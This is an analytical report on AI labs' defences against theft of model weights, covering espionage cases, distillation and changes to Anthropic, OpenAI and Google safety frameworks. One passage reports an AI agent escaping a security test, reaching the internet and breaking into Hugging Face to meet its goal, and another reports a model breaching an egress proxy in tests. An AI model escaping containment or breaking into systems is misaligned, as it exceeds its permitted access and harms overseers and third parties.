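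The public did not learn of the OpenAI intrusion for more than a year. In early 2023 a hacker copied details of the company's technology from an online forum where employees discussed it, according to Silicon UK's *Hacker Stole OpenAI Internal Documents*, which summarises a New York Times report of July 2024. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI's Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) also notes that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. OpenAI's executives told staff in April 2023 and informed the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

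#### The Google engineer

Ding's case is the best documented, because it went to trial. He joined Google in 2019 and began uploading confidential files to his personal cloud account in May 2022. By May 2023 he had uploaded more than 1,000, according to the expanded indictment of February 2025, as described in NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* The files covered Google's AI chips, a networking component, and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. They would help someone build the machines that train a large model, but the published accounts of what he took do not include model weights.

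While still at Google, Ding took part in investor meetings for one Chinese start-up and founded another, Zhisuan. A document he circulated for Zhisuan described Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. Prosecutors said he hid his trips to China by having an intern use his identification card at Google's offices.

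Prosecutors indicted Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, described the thefts as being for the benefit of the People's Republic of China. But on 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day.

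Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*), and in October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). So far, the case is good evidence that one employee could copy Google's secrets for about a year. It is much weaker evidence of a state operation, although commentators often cite it as one.

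#### Distillation

In late January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation. It suspected that DeepSeek had trained on answers from OpenAI's models, against OpenAI's terms of use. OpenAI did not claim that DeepSeek had obtained the models' weights.

American officials have since made the accusation much broader. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA warned that Chinese companies were systematically distilling American models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They accused six companies of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok (eSecurity Planet, 2026, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*). In November a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026)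 and a partner committee found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". If that is right, a rival might not bother to steal weights, because it could get much of the benefit by posing as a customer.

#### The hidden recorder

In October 2026, prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi employee of OpenAI, with trying to record audio in a company conference room with a device behind a television. According to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*, his lawyer called the allegations out of character and pointed out that prosecutors had charged him only under a recording law, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent.

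A device like this could pick up know-how but not a file of several terabytes. A 2026 RAND study by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues lists 44 ways to steal such know-how and notes that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can be enough.

### Has anyone stolen a closed model's weights?

By late November 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed such a theft. The closest cases were the leaks of LLaMA and the Mistral model, but both happened after the developers had given copies to outsiders.

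Around the end of September, few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights were publicly known, according to Alper's Reuters article *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. The article covered letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on their defences and on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get at their weights. The companies did not immediately comment. Khanna's request suggests that they do not routinely disclose such attempts.

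The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that no theft has occurred. OpenAI kept quiet about the 2023 intrusion for over a year, and most of the top-level state attacks known to RAND's experts never became public. A company may also fail to notice that someone has copied a file.

Some insiders go much further. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, said he was "90% sure" that Chinese spies were already inside both companies, according to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*. He did not name a spy or a theft in the reported interview. He blamed minimal vetting of staff. He may well be right that it is weaker than defence contractors' vetting, though OpenAI says it screens employees and Google lists background checks among its existing controls.

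### The warnings

The most prominent warning came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the safety of future models at OpenAI. He wrote an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing weights or key algorithmic secrets. He shared it with colleagues and some of the leadership, who he said mostly found it helpful. A few weeks later, after what he called a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members.

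It is not clear which incident Aschenbrenner meant. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) attributes the memo to the messaging breach of early 2023. But an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had dealt with that breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined. If both he and OpenAI are right, there was a second incident, and its details have never become public.

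#### Why did OpenAI dismiss him?

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024, and the two sides disagree about why. He gave his account that June in Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he said that human resources had formally warned him for going to the board, and that OpenAI later told him the memo was the reason it fired him rather than warning him again. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises his claim that human resources also called his worry about Chinese espionage "racist and unconstructive".

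The immediate cause was a document on safety and security measures that Aschenbrenner had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI said it contained sensitive information. Aschenbrenner replied that he had removed anything sensitive. He said the line OpenAI objected to, about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, reflected a timeline the company had already made public.

OpenAI said that Aschenbrenner's security concerns "did not lead to his separation" and that it disagreed with how he described its security. Morris adds that The Information had reported a different reason, an alleged leak to journalists. Outsiders can't settle the dispute from the public statements. For the frameworks, his passing remark that the board had "hassled leadership about security" after reading the memo matters more.

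#### The essays of June 2024

Aschenbrenner then made his case publicly in a series of essays, including Situational Awareness' *Lock Down the Labs*. He argued that American AI companies had the security of ordinary start-ups and would soon face the full effort of Chinese intelligence. He most feared the theft of a model that could automate AI research, because China could immediately use it to catch up. He said that defending weights against states would take new hardware and redesigned data centres, so companies had to start years before they had such a model.

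He did not think the weights of 2024 mattered much, and wrote that a stolen GPT-4 would do little for China without knowledge of how it was made. He considered leaks of know-how the more urgent problem and predicted that the companies would leak crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026. No public evidence shows that such a leak happened, although one could have happened in secret.

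Some of his evidence now looks weaker. He presented Ding's arrest as a case of Chinese espionage and "probably just the tip of the iceberg", but the court later found the link to the Chinese government unproven. He also wrote that Google DeepMind admitted to being at the lowest level of its own security scale. Google's framework labels that level "status quo", which suggests that Google was there, but it does not explicitly state which level Google had reached.

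His practical argument was stronger. A company that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown for security may lose ground to its rivals, even though all of them would be better off if everyone did the same. Google made much the same point eight months later when it called security a collective-action problem.

#### RAND and the government

RAND's May 2024 report was a warning as well as a set of standards, and Aschenbrenner called it the best public resource on the subject. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 paper on government-run AI development, draws on it to conclude that companies may be unable to stop a motivated state without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues that a national project built from existing components could contain Chinese implants, and that moving production home would take years.

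Most of Washington's public warnings about AI companies came after the upgrades. A congressional commission did call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" on AI in 2024, but it was asking the government to build the technology. The advisory on distillation, Khanna's letters, and the FBI director's statement after Alfozan's arrest that AI secrets were among the bureau's top counterintelligence priorities all date from September and October 2026, so they cannot have prompted anything the companies published in 2023, 2024 or 2025.

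### Which causes fit which upgrades?

The case that an incident prompted an upgrade is strongest when the incident came first, the company cited it, an insider has said it mattered, and nothing else explains the timing. Coming first is weak evidence, since by 2025 every upgrade followed several incidents. A citation is better evidence. The lack of a citation or an insider account counts only slightly against a cause, because companies have reasons not to publicize their failures and employees who speak up may risk their jobs.

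The table applies these questions to the most plausible candidates. "None known" means no insider has publicly credited the cause outside the company's official explanation.

| Upgrade | Candidate cause | Came first? | Company cites it? | Insider credits it? | What else explains the timing? | Case for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 (Sept 2023) | LLaMA leak | Yes | No | None known | White House commitments of July 2023 | Weak |
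| | RAND's draft report | Yes | Yes | None known | The same commitments | Strong for the content, not the date |
| OpenAI Beta (Dec 2023) | Messaging intrusion | Yes | No | None known | White House commitments; Anthropic's example | Weak |
| | Aschenbrenner's memo | Unclear | No | He says it put pressure on leadership | The same | Possible |
| Google 1.0 (May 2024) | Ding's indictment | Yes | No | None known | Seoul summit days later | Weak |
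| Anthropic 2.0 (Oct 2024) | Warnings about states | Yes | RAND's report, as guidance | None known | A year's experience with version 1.0 | Very weak |
| Google 2.0 (Feb 2025) | DeepSeek claims | Yes, by about a week | No | None known | Seoul deadline | Very weak |
| | RAND's report | Yes | Yes | None known | Seoul deadline | Strong for the content, not the date |
| OpenAI 2 (April 2025) | DeepSeek claims | Yes | No | None known | Models nearing the High threshold | Weak |
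| Anthropic activates ASL-3 (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4 nearing a threshold | Yes | Yes | None known | No better explanation | Strong |
| Google 3.1 (April 2026) | Ding's conviction | Yes | No | None known | California's new law | Possible |
| OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) | New legal duties | Yes | Yes | None known | No better explanation | Strong |

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 is the easiest upgrade to explain. The company attributed it to the uncertainty about Claude Opus 4, had already prepared for it and mentioned no breach. Neither that uncertainty nor any known incident explains why Anthropic had narrowed the standard eight days earlier.

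The DeepSeek claims probably did not prompt Google's version 2.0. They came only about a week before it, which is very little time for a large company to revise its security policy, have it approved and publish it. In May 2024, long before anyone accused DeepSeek, Google had announced that it aimed to have its framework working by early 2025. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had also agreed to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit, which opened six days after Google's version 2.0 appeared. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and G42 published theirs within a few days of that deadline.

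Google's stated reasons support the same conclusion. Google DeepMind said it had drawn on "wider research" and on work with experts in industry, universities and government, and it praised the Seoul commitments. RAND's security levels would also have been an odd response to DeepSeek, because they protect against the copying of model weights, while OpenAI's complaint was that its models' answers had been copied.

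Anthropic dropped its commitment to monitor for distillation three months before the DeepSeek claims, and didn't restore it in the March or May 2025 versions of its framework. This suggests that the claims didn't change Anthropic's view of what its framework should cover.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy is also hard to reconcile with the warnings about states, since it dropped the promise to make targeted theft by a state expensive. Anthropic may have taken the warnings seriously and concluded that only ASL-4 could address them, but the warnings did not lead it to strengthen the standard it was about to use.

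The growing capabilities of OpenAI's own models are a likelier trigger for its version 2 than DeepSeek. In February 2025 OpenAI said that its models were on the cusp of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have made them high-risk under the Beta. OpenAI therefore needed a usable security standard soon, and three months after publishing version 2 it treated ChatGPT agent as High. The old intrusion may still have influenced the list of security practices, which covers access, monitoring and response to attacks, but almost any list of good practices would include those.

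#### Did the Ding case lead to SL2+?

Google's April 2026 upgrade is the only one that an espionage case could plausibly have prompted. A jury had convicted a former Google engineer less than three months earlier, and the higher security level is aimed partly at insiders.

There are two problems with attributing the upgrade to Ding's conviction. First, Google knew about his thefts before his indictment in March 2024, yet both versions of its framework published in 2025 kept SL2 for dangerous models. It learned little new about its defences from the conviction. Second, version 3.1 extended Google's security goals to cover tampering with weights, which Ding was never accused of.

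California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, covers both insiders and tampering, which could explain why Google paid attention to insiders and added tampering. Google does not say that the law led it to raise the level, so this is an inference from the wording and the dates. The Ding case may have made Google more willing to spend money on insider risk, but the law matches the wording more closely.

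### Practice and published promises

The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had sped up an existing security clampdown after DeepSeek released its model in January. If the report is accurate, the release affected OpenAI's security practices, although the framework OpenAI published in April shows no sign of this.

Employee training shows the same gap. OpenAI tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport and to wipe whiteboards in case someone has recruited the cleaners to spy. It also warns them about spies who offer sex or romance, and describes a stranger who befriends an employee at a playground and asks about work. Mint reports that OpenAI was giving such warnings before Alfozan's arrest, and that staff at Anthropic and Google have received similar ones. These precautions protect know-how at least as much as weights, and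 a company could adopt them without changing a framework that lists threat modelling and access controls.

One reason for this is that the frameworks raise security requirements when a model becomes more dangerous, and a security breach does not make a model more capable. A security team can also fix its defenses within days, while a framework revision needs senior approval and reveals to the public, including potential attackers, that something has changed. The weak entries in the table are therefore evidence only about the frameworks, and do not show that the companies ignored the incidents.

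In June 2024, OpenAI also appointed Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, to its board. Silicon UK links the appointment to protecting ChatGPT from cyberattacks. Nakasone joined after Aschenbrenner's memo and a few weeks before the public learned of the 2023 intrusion. The memo or the intrusion could have influenced the appointment, but OpenAI has not said so. The appointment did not change the Beta framework then in force.

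The incident with the most visible effect was a break-in by an AI agent, not a theft from an AI company. In July 2026 an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped a security test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to meet its testing goal, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*. OpenAI tightened its security within weeks, though partly to prepare for Astra. Four months later, it still had not published the promised rewrite of its framework.

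## What became of the promised defences against state attackers?

As of late November 2026, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a security standard designed to stop a government from stealing model weights. Anthropic named one, ASL-4, in 2023 and in 2025 required it for some future models, but dropped the requirement in February 2026 without ever saying what the standard involved. OpenAI never promised to stop governments, but it said it would have to specify stronger security for models at its Critical threshold. It released the first such model in September 2026, under a framework that still didn't define that security. Google DeepMind recommends SL4, which should stop most ordinary state operations, for models that automate AI research. It has reported no such model.

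### ASL-4 before 2026

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy contained only an early sketch of ASL-4. Anthropic imagined keeping the weights in facilities as secure as those of intelligence agencies, and warned that this would take "multiple years of advance planning". It also promised to define the tests for ASL-4 before it trained any ASL-3 model. Knowing how to recognise the next level before reaching it gives a company some time to prepare.

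That promise is missing from version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025. Anthropic did not mention the omission in its summary of the changes, and Obsolete accused the company in a May 2025 article of backpedalling over ASL-4. In version 2.1, Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. Under this deadline, Anthropic could publish its standard against states a week before it needed to meet it, which is too little time to build a secure data centre.

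Version 2.1 did supply part of what the old promise was for. It set out two thresholds above ASL-3, and did so before Anthropic placed any model under ASL-3:

- **CBRN-4.** The model substantially helps a moderately resourced state weapons programme that already has expert teams, for instance by designing new weapons.
- **AI R&D-5.** The model dramatically speeds up AI progress.

A threshold is still not a test. It says which ability matters but not how to find out whether a model has it.

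Connecting these thresholds to theft by states made sense. Anthropic had left states out of ASL-3 because a government with its own weapons scientists would gain little from a model that helps beginners. A model at CBRN-4 helps such a government, so that argument doesn't apply there. A model at AI R&D-5 would be valuable to anyone with enough computing power to use it, including several governments. Anthropic thought even ASL-4 security might not be enough at that threshold.

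But Anthropic left the content of ASL-4 to "a future update". It said only that the standard would protect against theft by "state-level adversaries", which could have meant anything from SL4 to SL5.

| Version | Protection against targeted theft by states | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (2023) | Sketched for ASL-4 models; ASL-3 had to make theft expensive | Early ideas |
| 2.0 (2024) | Expected at the AI research threshold | Largely undefined |
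| 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Required at AI R&D-5, expected at CBRN-4 | Left to "a future update" |
| 3.0 to 3.3 (2026) | No longer a fixed requirement on Anthropic alone | Split between recommendations for the industry and Anthropic's own goals |

### Why Anthropic dropped the requirement

Version 3.0 replaced these placeholders in February 2026 but did not define ASL-4. Anthropic explained that it had deliberately left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them. It had also hoped that other companies and governments would join in by then. It had planned to adopt the safeguards itself when a model crossed a threshold and use the evidence to persuade everyone else.

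The evidence about biological risk was too ambiguous to persuade anyone. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to get a better answer, but the results were still unclear. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are released before they finish. Meanwhile, the US government had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth.

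Anthropic's other reason was cost. It had managed ASL-3 alone at a reasonable cost, but thought the safeguards at higher levels "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". Anthropic had been more optimistic eleven months earlier in version 2.1, where it introduced its table of required safeguards, including ASL-4, by saying it believed they were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". The two statements are compatible if Anthropic assumed in 2025 that others would share the work, and it did say then that it would urge the whole industry to adopt the safeguards. But the requirement in version 2.1 applied to Anthropic whether or not other companies adopted them.

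To show how hard the problem was, Anthropic cited RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible". That supports dropping ASL-4 only if ASL-4 meant SL5, because RAND did not say the same of SL4. Anthropic could have committed to SL4 and said that SL5 would need government help. It did not discuss this option in its announcement.

Anthropic discussed defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would have gone against the purpose of the policy. The company deserves some credit for this, because a weak ASL-4 would have let it appear to keep its promise, and outsiders would have struggled to show otherwise.

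#### Was the requirement about to apply?

As far as Anthropic has disclosed, no model had reached either of the thresholds linked to ASL-4. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed even AI R&D-4, a threshold that requires only ASL-3 security and concerns the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's work. But it said that confidently ruling out this ability was becoming "increasingly difficult" and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like.

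Under the old policy, Anthropic had to act as though a model had crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise. A company that is struggling to rule out AI R&D-4 has reason to think about AI R&D-5. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy before reaching the higher levels. It therefore removed the ASL-4 requirement without having broken it, when it could see that its models were approaching the threshold.

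### Recommendations, goals and moonshots

Anthropic now publishes one set of safeguards that it plans to implement regardless of what its competitors do, and a more ambitious set, matched to capabilities, that it thinks would manage the risks adequately if the whole industry adopted it. Version 2.2 would have required Anthropic to protect a model that reached AI R&D-5 against state attackers, whereas version 3.0 presents the most demanding protections as recommendations for the whole industry, including Anthropic. This is close to the position Google DeepMind took a year earlier, when it recommended security levels and warned that they would achieve little unless everyone applied them.

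Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The policy requires the company to publish one, but the goals inside it are "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and Anthropic promises to grade its own progress. Two of the goals it gave as examples in February bear on theft by states:

- launching "moonshot R&D" projects to look for ambitious and possibly unconventional ways to reach unprecedented levels of information security;
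- keeping central records of all its critical AI development, and using AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI.

The records could help catch a spy on the staff, whom the ASL-3 Security Standard does not cover. The moonshots are the closest thing to a successor to ASL-4, because SL5 depends on technology that does not yet exist.

On 2 April 2026, 37 days after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic reported that it had launched the moonshot projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for the work itself. This is real but modest progress, because the original goal was only to start, and the launch doesn't show that the weights are any harder to steal. Anthropic also reported that day that it had met its goal of producing an internal report on whether changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards.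 The goal it met in October concerned jailbreaks. None of these is a defence against a state, and Anthropic's list of updates up to 26 May does not include completion of the central records.

The new policy does make Anthropic disclose more about what it has not done. Its Risk Reports, due every three to six months, must address any gaps between the company's current security and its recommendations for the industry. In the first report, Anthropic admitted that stopping states would take more investment than it had made, a kind of disclosure that version 2.2 never required. However, the policy does not oblige Anthropic to close the gap by any date.

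#### What the later versions changed

The three revisions after version 3.0 do not seem to have restored the requirement, since Anthropic lists no new security standard among their changes. One change in version 3.1 does affect when the strongest recommendations apply. The threshold for AI research had referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which could mean either doubling the rate at which AI systems improve or doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic chose the first meaning and said that this did not significantly change the policy. Doubling the rate of improvement is probably harder, because progress also depends on computing power, and researchers who work twice as fast with the same number of chips may not produce twice the progress.

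Version 3.1 also makes clear that Anthropic may pause development whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, even if the policy does not require one. Anthropic could always do this, as can any company, so the clarification gives no evidence of whether it would pause rather than train a model that it cannot protect from a foreign government.

### The case against Anthropic's change

The best argument against version 3.0 comes from Anthropic's own account of what worked. Anthropic credits the old policy with forcing it to build stronger safeguards, such as the increasingly accurate filters for dangerous content that it developed to comply with the ASL-3 Deployment Standard. It says the goals in the Roadmap will provide the same kind of pressure. But if Anthropic misses a goal, it has to publish a poor grade, whereas missing a requirement would have meant restricting the model. Because a restriction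 is much worse for a company with a product to sell, the requirement was the more useful promise.

Commitments are needed only for things that may turn out to be difficult or unpopular. Anthropic's promise to guard its most dangerous models against states was valuable because competitors might not do the same and governments might not help. Anthropic now gives those as its reasons for dropping the promise. By its own account, it recognised early on that it probably couldn't provide some of the later safeguards alone, so the difficulty was not a surprise. Zvi's complaint that none of the three leading companies will commit to anything applies most strongly here.

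Anthropic can reply that keeping the requirement might have achieved very little. If it had reached AI R&D-5 first and stopped because it could not protect the model, competitors with weaker security would probably have reached the same point some months later, and a state could have stolen the model from them. The world would have gained those months, but Anthropic would have lost its influence over what followed. This is a serious argument against stopping, though its strength depends on how much a few months matter. It doesn't justify leaving ASL-4 undefined for the 29 months between version 1.0 and version 3.0, when Anthropic could have described the standard and reported its progress.

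Anthropic did some relevant work in that time, such as its limits on outgoing data. Any other work it did towards ASL-4 is not public.

### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI, by contrast, left the security for Critical models undefined in version 2 of its framework, but said it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

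The thresholds are high. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. In AI self-improvement, a model is Critical if it produces a generation of progress, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps doing so for several months. It also qualifies if it is a superhuman research scientist. Anthropic had required protection against states for much the same kind of model.

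OpenAI said little about what the security would involve. Its approach would have to withstand malicious insiders, malicious outsiders and misaligned models, but OpenAI did not say whether the outsiders included governments. The security practices in its appendix are for High models only. OpenAI had no Critical models in April 2025, and said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level.

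This arrangement gives a company a stronger reason to fill the gap than a placeholder like ASL-4 does, because the company has to stop work until it does so. But that also gives it a reason to hurry, and under OpenAI's framework the same company decides what counts as enough.

### What happened when Astra reached the threshold

OpenAI tested this rule in August 2026. In July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, it paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, to make its research systems more secure. On 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), along with stricter controls for its more capable models, including "enhanced model weight protections and encryption", isolated test environments,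 and restricted access to networks and tools. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

Eleven days later, some of Astra's training and testing met the requirements and had continued or restarted, while a "significant number" of workloads were still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that monitoring alone added roughly 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covered. On 28 August OpenAI restarted the largest training run it had held back. On 1 September, in its post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model and said the safeguards were sufficient for release. The release began two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

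#### Did OpenAI halt development?

OpenAI stopped only the work on Astra that fell short of its new controls. Whether this complied with the framework depends on what it means to have "specified" a Critical standard. If OpenAI wrote down internally what a Critical model needs, and then allowed only work that met that standard, it arguably complied, since the framework does not say that the standard must be public. Also, on 7 August OpenAI had only failed to rule out that Astra reached the Critical threshold, although it has treated earlier models as High on the same basis.

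If a Critical standard means an addition to the framework, like the appendix for High models, then OpenAI had not specified one and should have halted. OpenAI had expected, but had not promised, to update the framework before any model became Critical. It did not update it, so outsiders cannot compare Astra's protections with any published standard for a Critical model.

The pauses still held back OpenAI's largest training run for weeks, and the company might well have skipped some of them without the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says the framework guided its response. A rule that makes a leading company accept such a delay has some force, even if the company interprets the rule itself.

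#### How well does OpenAI protect Astra's weights?

The Critical designation led OpenAI to strengthen weight security, but most of the work addressed other risks. *Path to Astra* names two routes to severe harm that OpenAI's safeguards had to cover: a malicious person using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions by itself. It does not list theft of the weights as a third, although theft would defeat almost all the safeguards OpenAI had built against malicious use.

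OpenAI's own test results show how important it is to prevent theft of the weights. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that with its normal safeguards, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to write a working demonstration of an attack on a software flaw. With the looser settings OpenAI gives vetted defenders, it completed 92 per cent. Someone who stole the weights could ignore both settings and train away the refusals. In tests by OpenAI's own experts, Astra took 29 hours to break out of a widely used browser, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official release, which had extra protections.

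The security company Irregular was a little less impressed. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges of the hardest kind, compared with 34 for the previous model, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. The most capable states already have teams who can do such work, so a stolen copy of the model may mainly give them speed and scale, while a less capable government could gain much more.

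OpenAI says little about how it protects Astra's weights. It says it encrypts the model's checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, and has tightened access to them. It also says it restricts outgoing data, runs a programme against insider risk, and has dedicated tools to detect and hinder exfiltration. Encrypting checkpoints protects them in storage, but does not protect weights in use on a server that an attacker has taken over. Protecting those weights would take confidential computing, which OpenAI does not mention using for Astra.

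OpenAI also does not say which thieves these measures should stop. It considers state programmes when it analyses who might misuse Astra for biological weapons, but it does not discuss governments stealing the model's weights.

In one test, OpenAI gave Astra 22 challenges based on the kinds of software that the company's internal systems use. Astra broke through 10 of them, while its predecessor broke through one. The 10 included one of three egress proxies, programs that control what data may leave a network. OpenAI says it does not rely on this software alone, because further barriers surround it. Still, a government with a model like Astra could get through some software barriers far more cheaply than RAND assumed in 2024, which strengthens RAND's case for relying on hardware at the critical points.

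### Who could write the missing standard?

In 2023, a company that wanted to defend its weights against states had no detailed standard to adopt, and the benchmarks RAND published in 2024 were only examples. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in May 2026, is an attempt to turn RAND's highest security level into a proper standard. OpenAI's framework and version 3.1 of Google's framework predate it. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's framework took effect on 26 May, and the company's summary of the changes does not mention SL5.

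A standard of this kind could help even before anyone can meet it. Designers of data centres and chips need to know years in advance what to build, and a company cannot easily order hardware to meet a requirement that mentions only "state-level adversaries". The standard would also make a vague promise harder to defend, because a company that named no standard could no longer say that none existed and would have to explain why it rejected this one. But the standard would not fund the work or give a company the intelligence that governments hold about each other's methods.

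Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, has proposed a national effort to solve the problem. The economic case is strong. Much of the technology SL5 requires would be equally useful to every leading developer, so it is wasteful for each to invent it separately, and no company has much reason to pay for research that also protects its competitors. A government can also vet staff and share secret warnings in ways a company cannot. The main drawback is that the more a government does to guard the weights, the easier it may be for it to take control of them.

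### Prudence or retreat?

There is a reasonable case for leaving the highest standards undefined. In 2023 nobody knew which defences would work against states three years later. Confidential computing was still not ready for production in mid-2024, and Anthropic later found its lists of ASL-3 controls too rigid. A company that wrote detailed rules for ASL-4 in 2023 would probably have had to rewrite them, and might have bought the wrong equipment first.

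But this argument justifies postponing the methods much better than it justifies postponing the aim. Anthropic could have said in 2023 or 2025 that ASL-4 security should stop most ordinary state operations, or even top-priority ones, and left the engineering for later. Google did roughly this when it recommended SL4. OpenAI could have named the attackers that its Critical security had to stop. The companies could have set these aims without knowing anything about future hardware, and doing so would have made it possible to judge whether they were getting closer.

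Both companies' histories therefore fit the less flattering explanation better, though not equally well. Anthropic retreated openly, dropping a requirement before the requirement applied and explaining why at length, and it now has to report the gap. OpenAI's requirement did apply, and the company accepted real delays because of it. It then decided for itself, in under four weeks, that its protections were sufficient, and it has published no standard that anyone else can use to check them.

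The delay may do more harm than the broken expectations. RAND gave five years as an example of how long the technology for SL5 might take. If it takes that long, a company that began when Anthropic first warned of years of planning would have it around the end of 2028, and one that began with the moonshot projects of spring 2026 would have it in 2031.

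## Did the protections match the attackers named?

Of the three companies, only Anthropic lists the attackers its working standard should stop, but it has published too little for outsiders to judge whether the standard would stop them. Anthropic and Google leave out some attackers, including foreign governments, which have much more to gain from stealing the models of late 2026 than those of 2023.

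### Which attackers does each standard cover?

In the table below, "covered" means the company's text says a system that meets the standard should stop most attackers of that grade. "Excluded" means the text leaves those attackers out or names a RAND level that does not extend to them. "Unstated" means the text does not make clear whether they are covered. OC3 has two columns because RAND puts criminal syndicates and insiders in one grade, while the companies often treat them differently.

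| Standard | OC1: amateurs | OC2: lone professionals | OC3: criminal syndicates | OC3: insiders | OC4: ordinary state operations | OC5: top-priority state operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, end of 2025: ASL-3 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded if they can get access | Excluded if targeted | Excluded |
| Anthropic, late 2026: ASL-3 protections | Covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded if they can get access | Excluded if targeted | Excluded |
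| Google, end of 2025: SL2 for misuse | Covered | Covered | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| Google, late 2026: SL2+ for misuse | Covered | Covered | Unstated | Unstated | Excluded | Excluded |
| Google, both dates: SL4 for automated AI research | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Excluded |
| OpenAI, end of 2025: High standard | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |
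| OpenAI, late 2026: High standard, with no published Critical standard | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated | Unstated |

Google has an extra row because its strongest recommendation applies to a model that, as far as outsiders know, does not yet exist. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends SL4 for a model that can do all the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. Google's present models are much closer to the misuse thresholds, as its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon showed, so SL2+ is a better guide to the protection Google thinks they may soon need.

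Anthropic's two rows are identical because it has kept the old standard as its own plan. In version 3.4 of its policy, in force since 8 July 2026, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The late 2026 row assumes that these protections still have the limits of version 2.2. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report supports that assumption, since it again leaves out states and sophisticated insiders.

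The practices OpenAI lists would probably stop an amateur from stealing its weights, but OpenAI does not link them to any grade of attacker.

### Where the labels mislead

A regulator who accepted ASL-3 as proof of RAND's SL3 would be accepting a standard that no longer covers insiders with access to the weights, such as a dishonest engineer.

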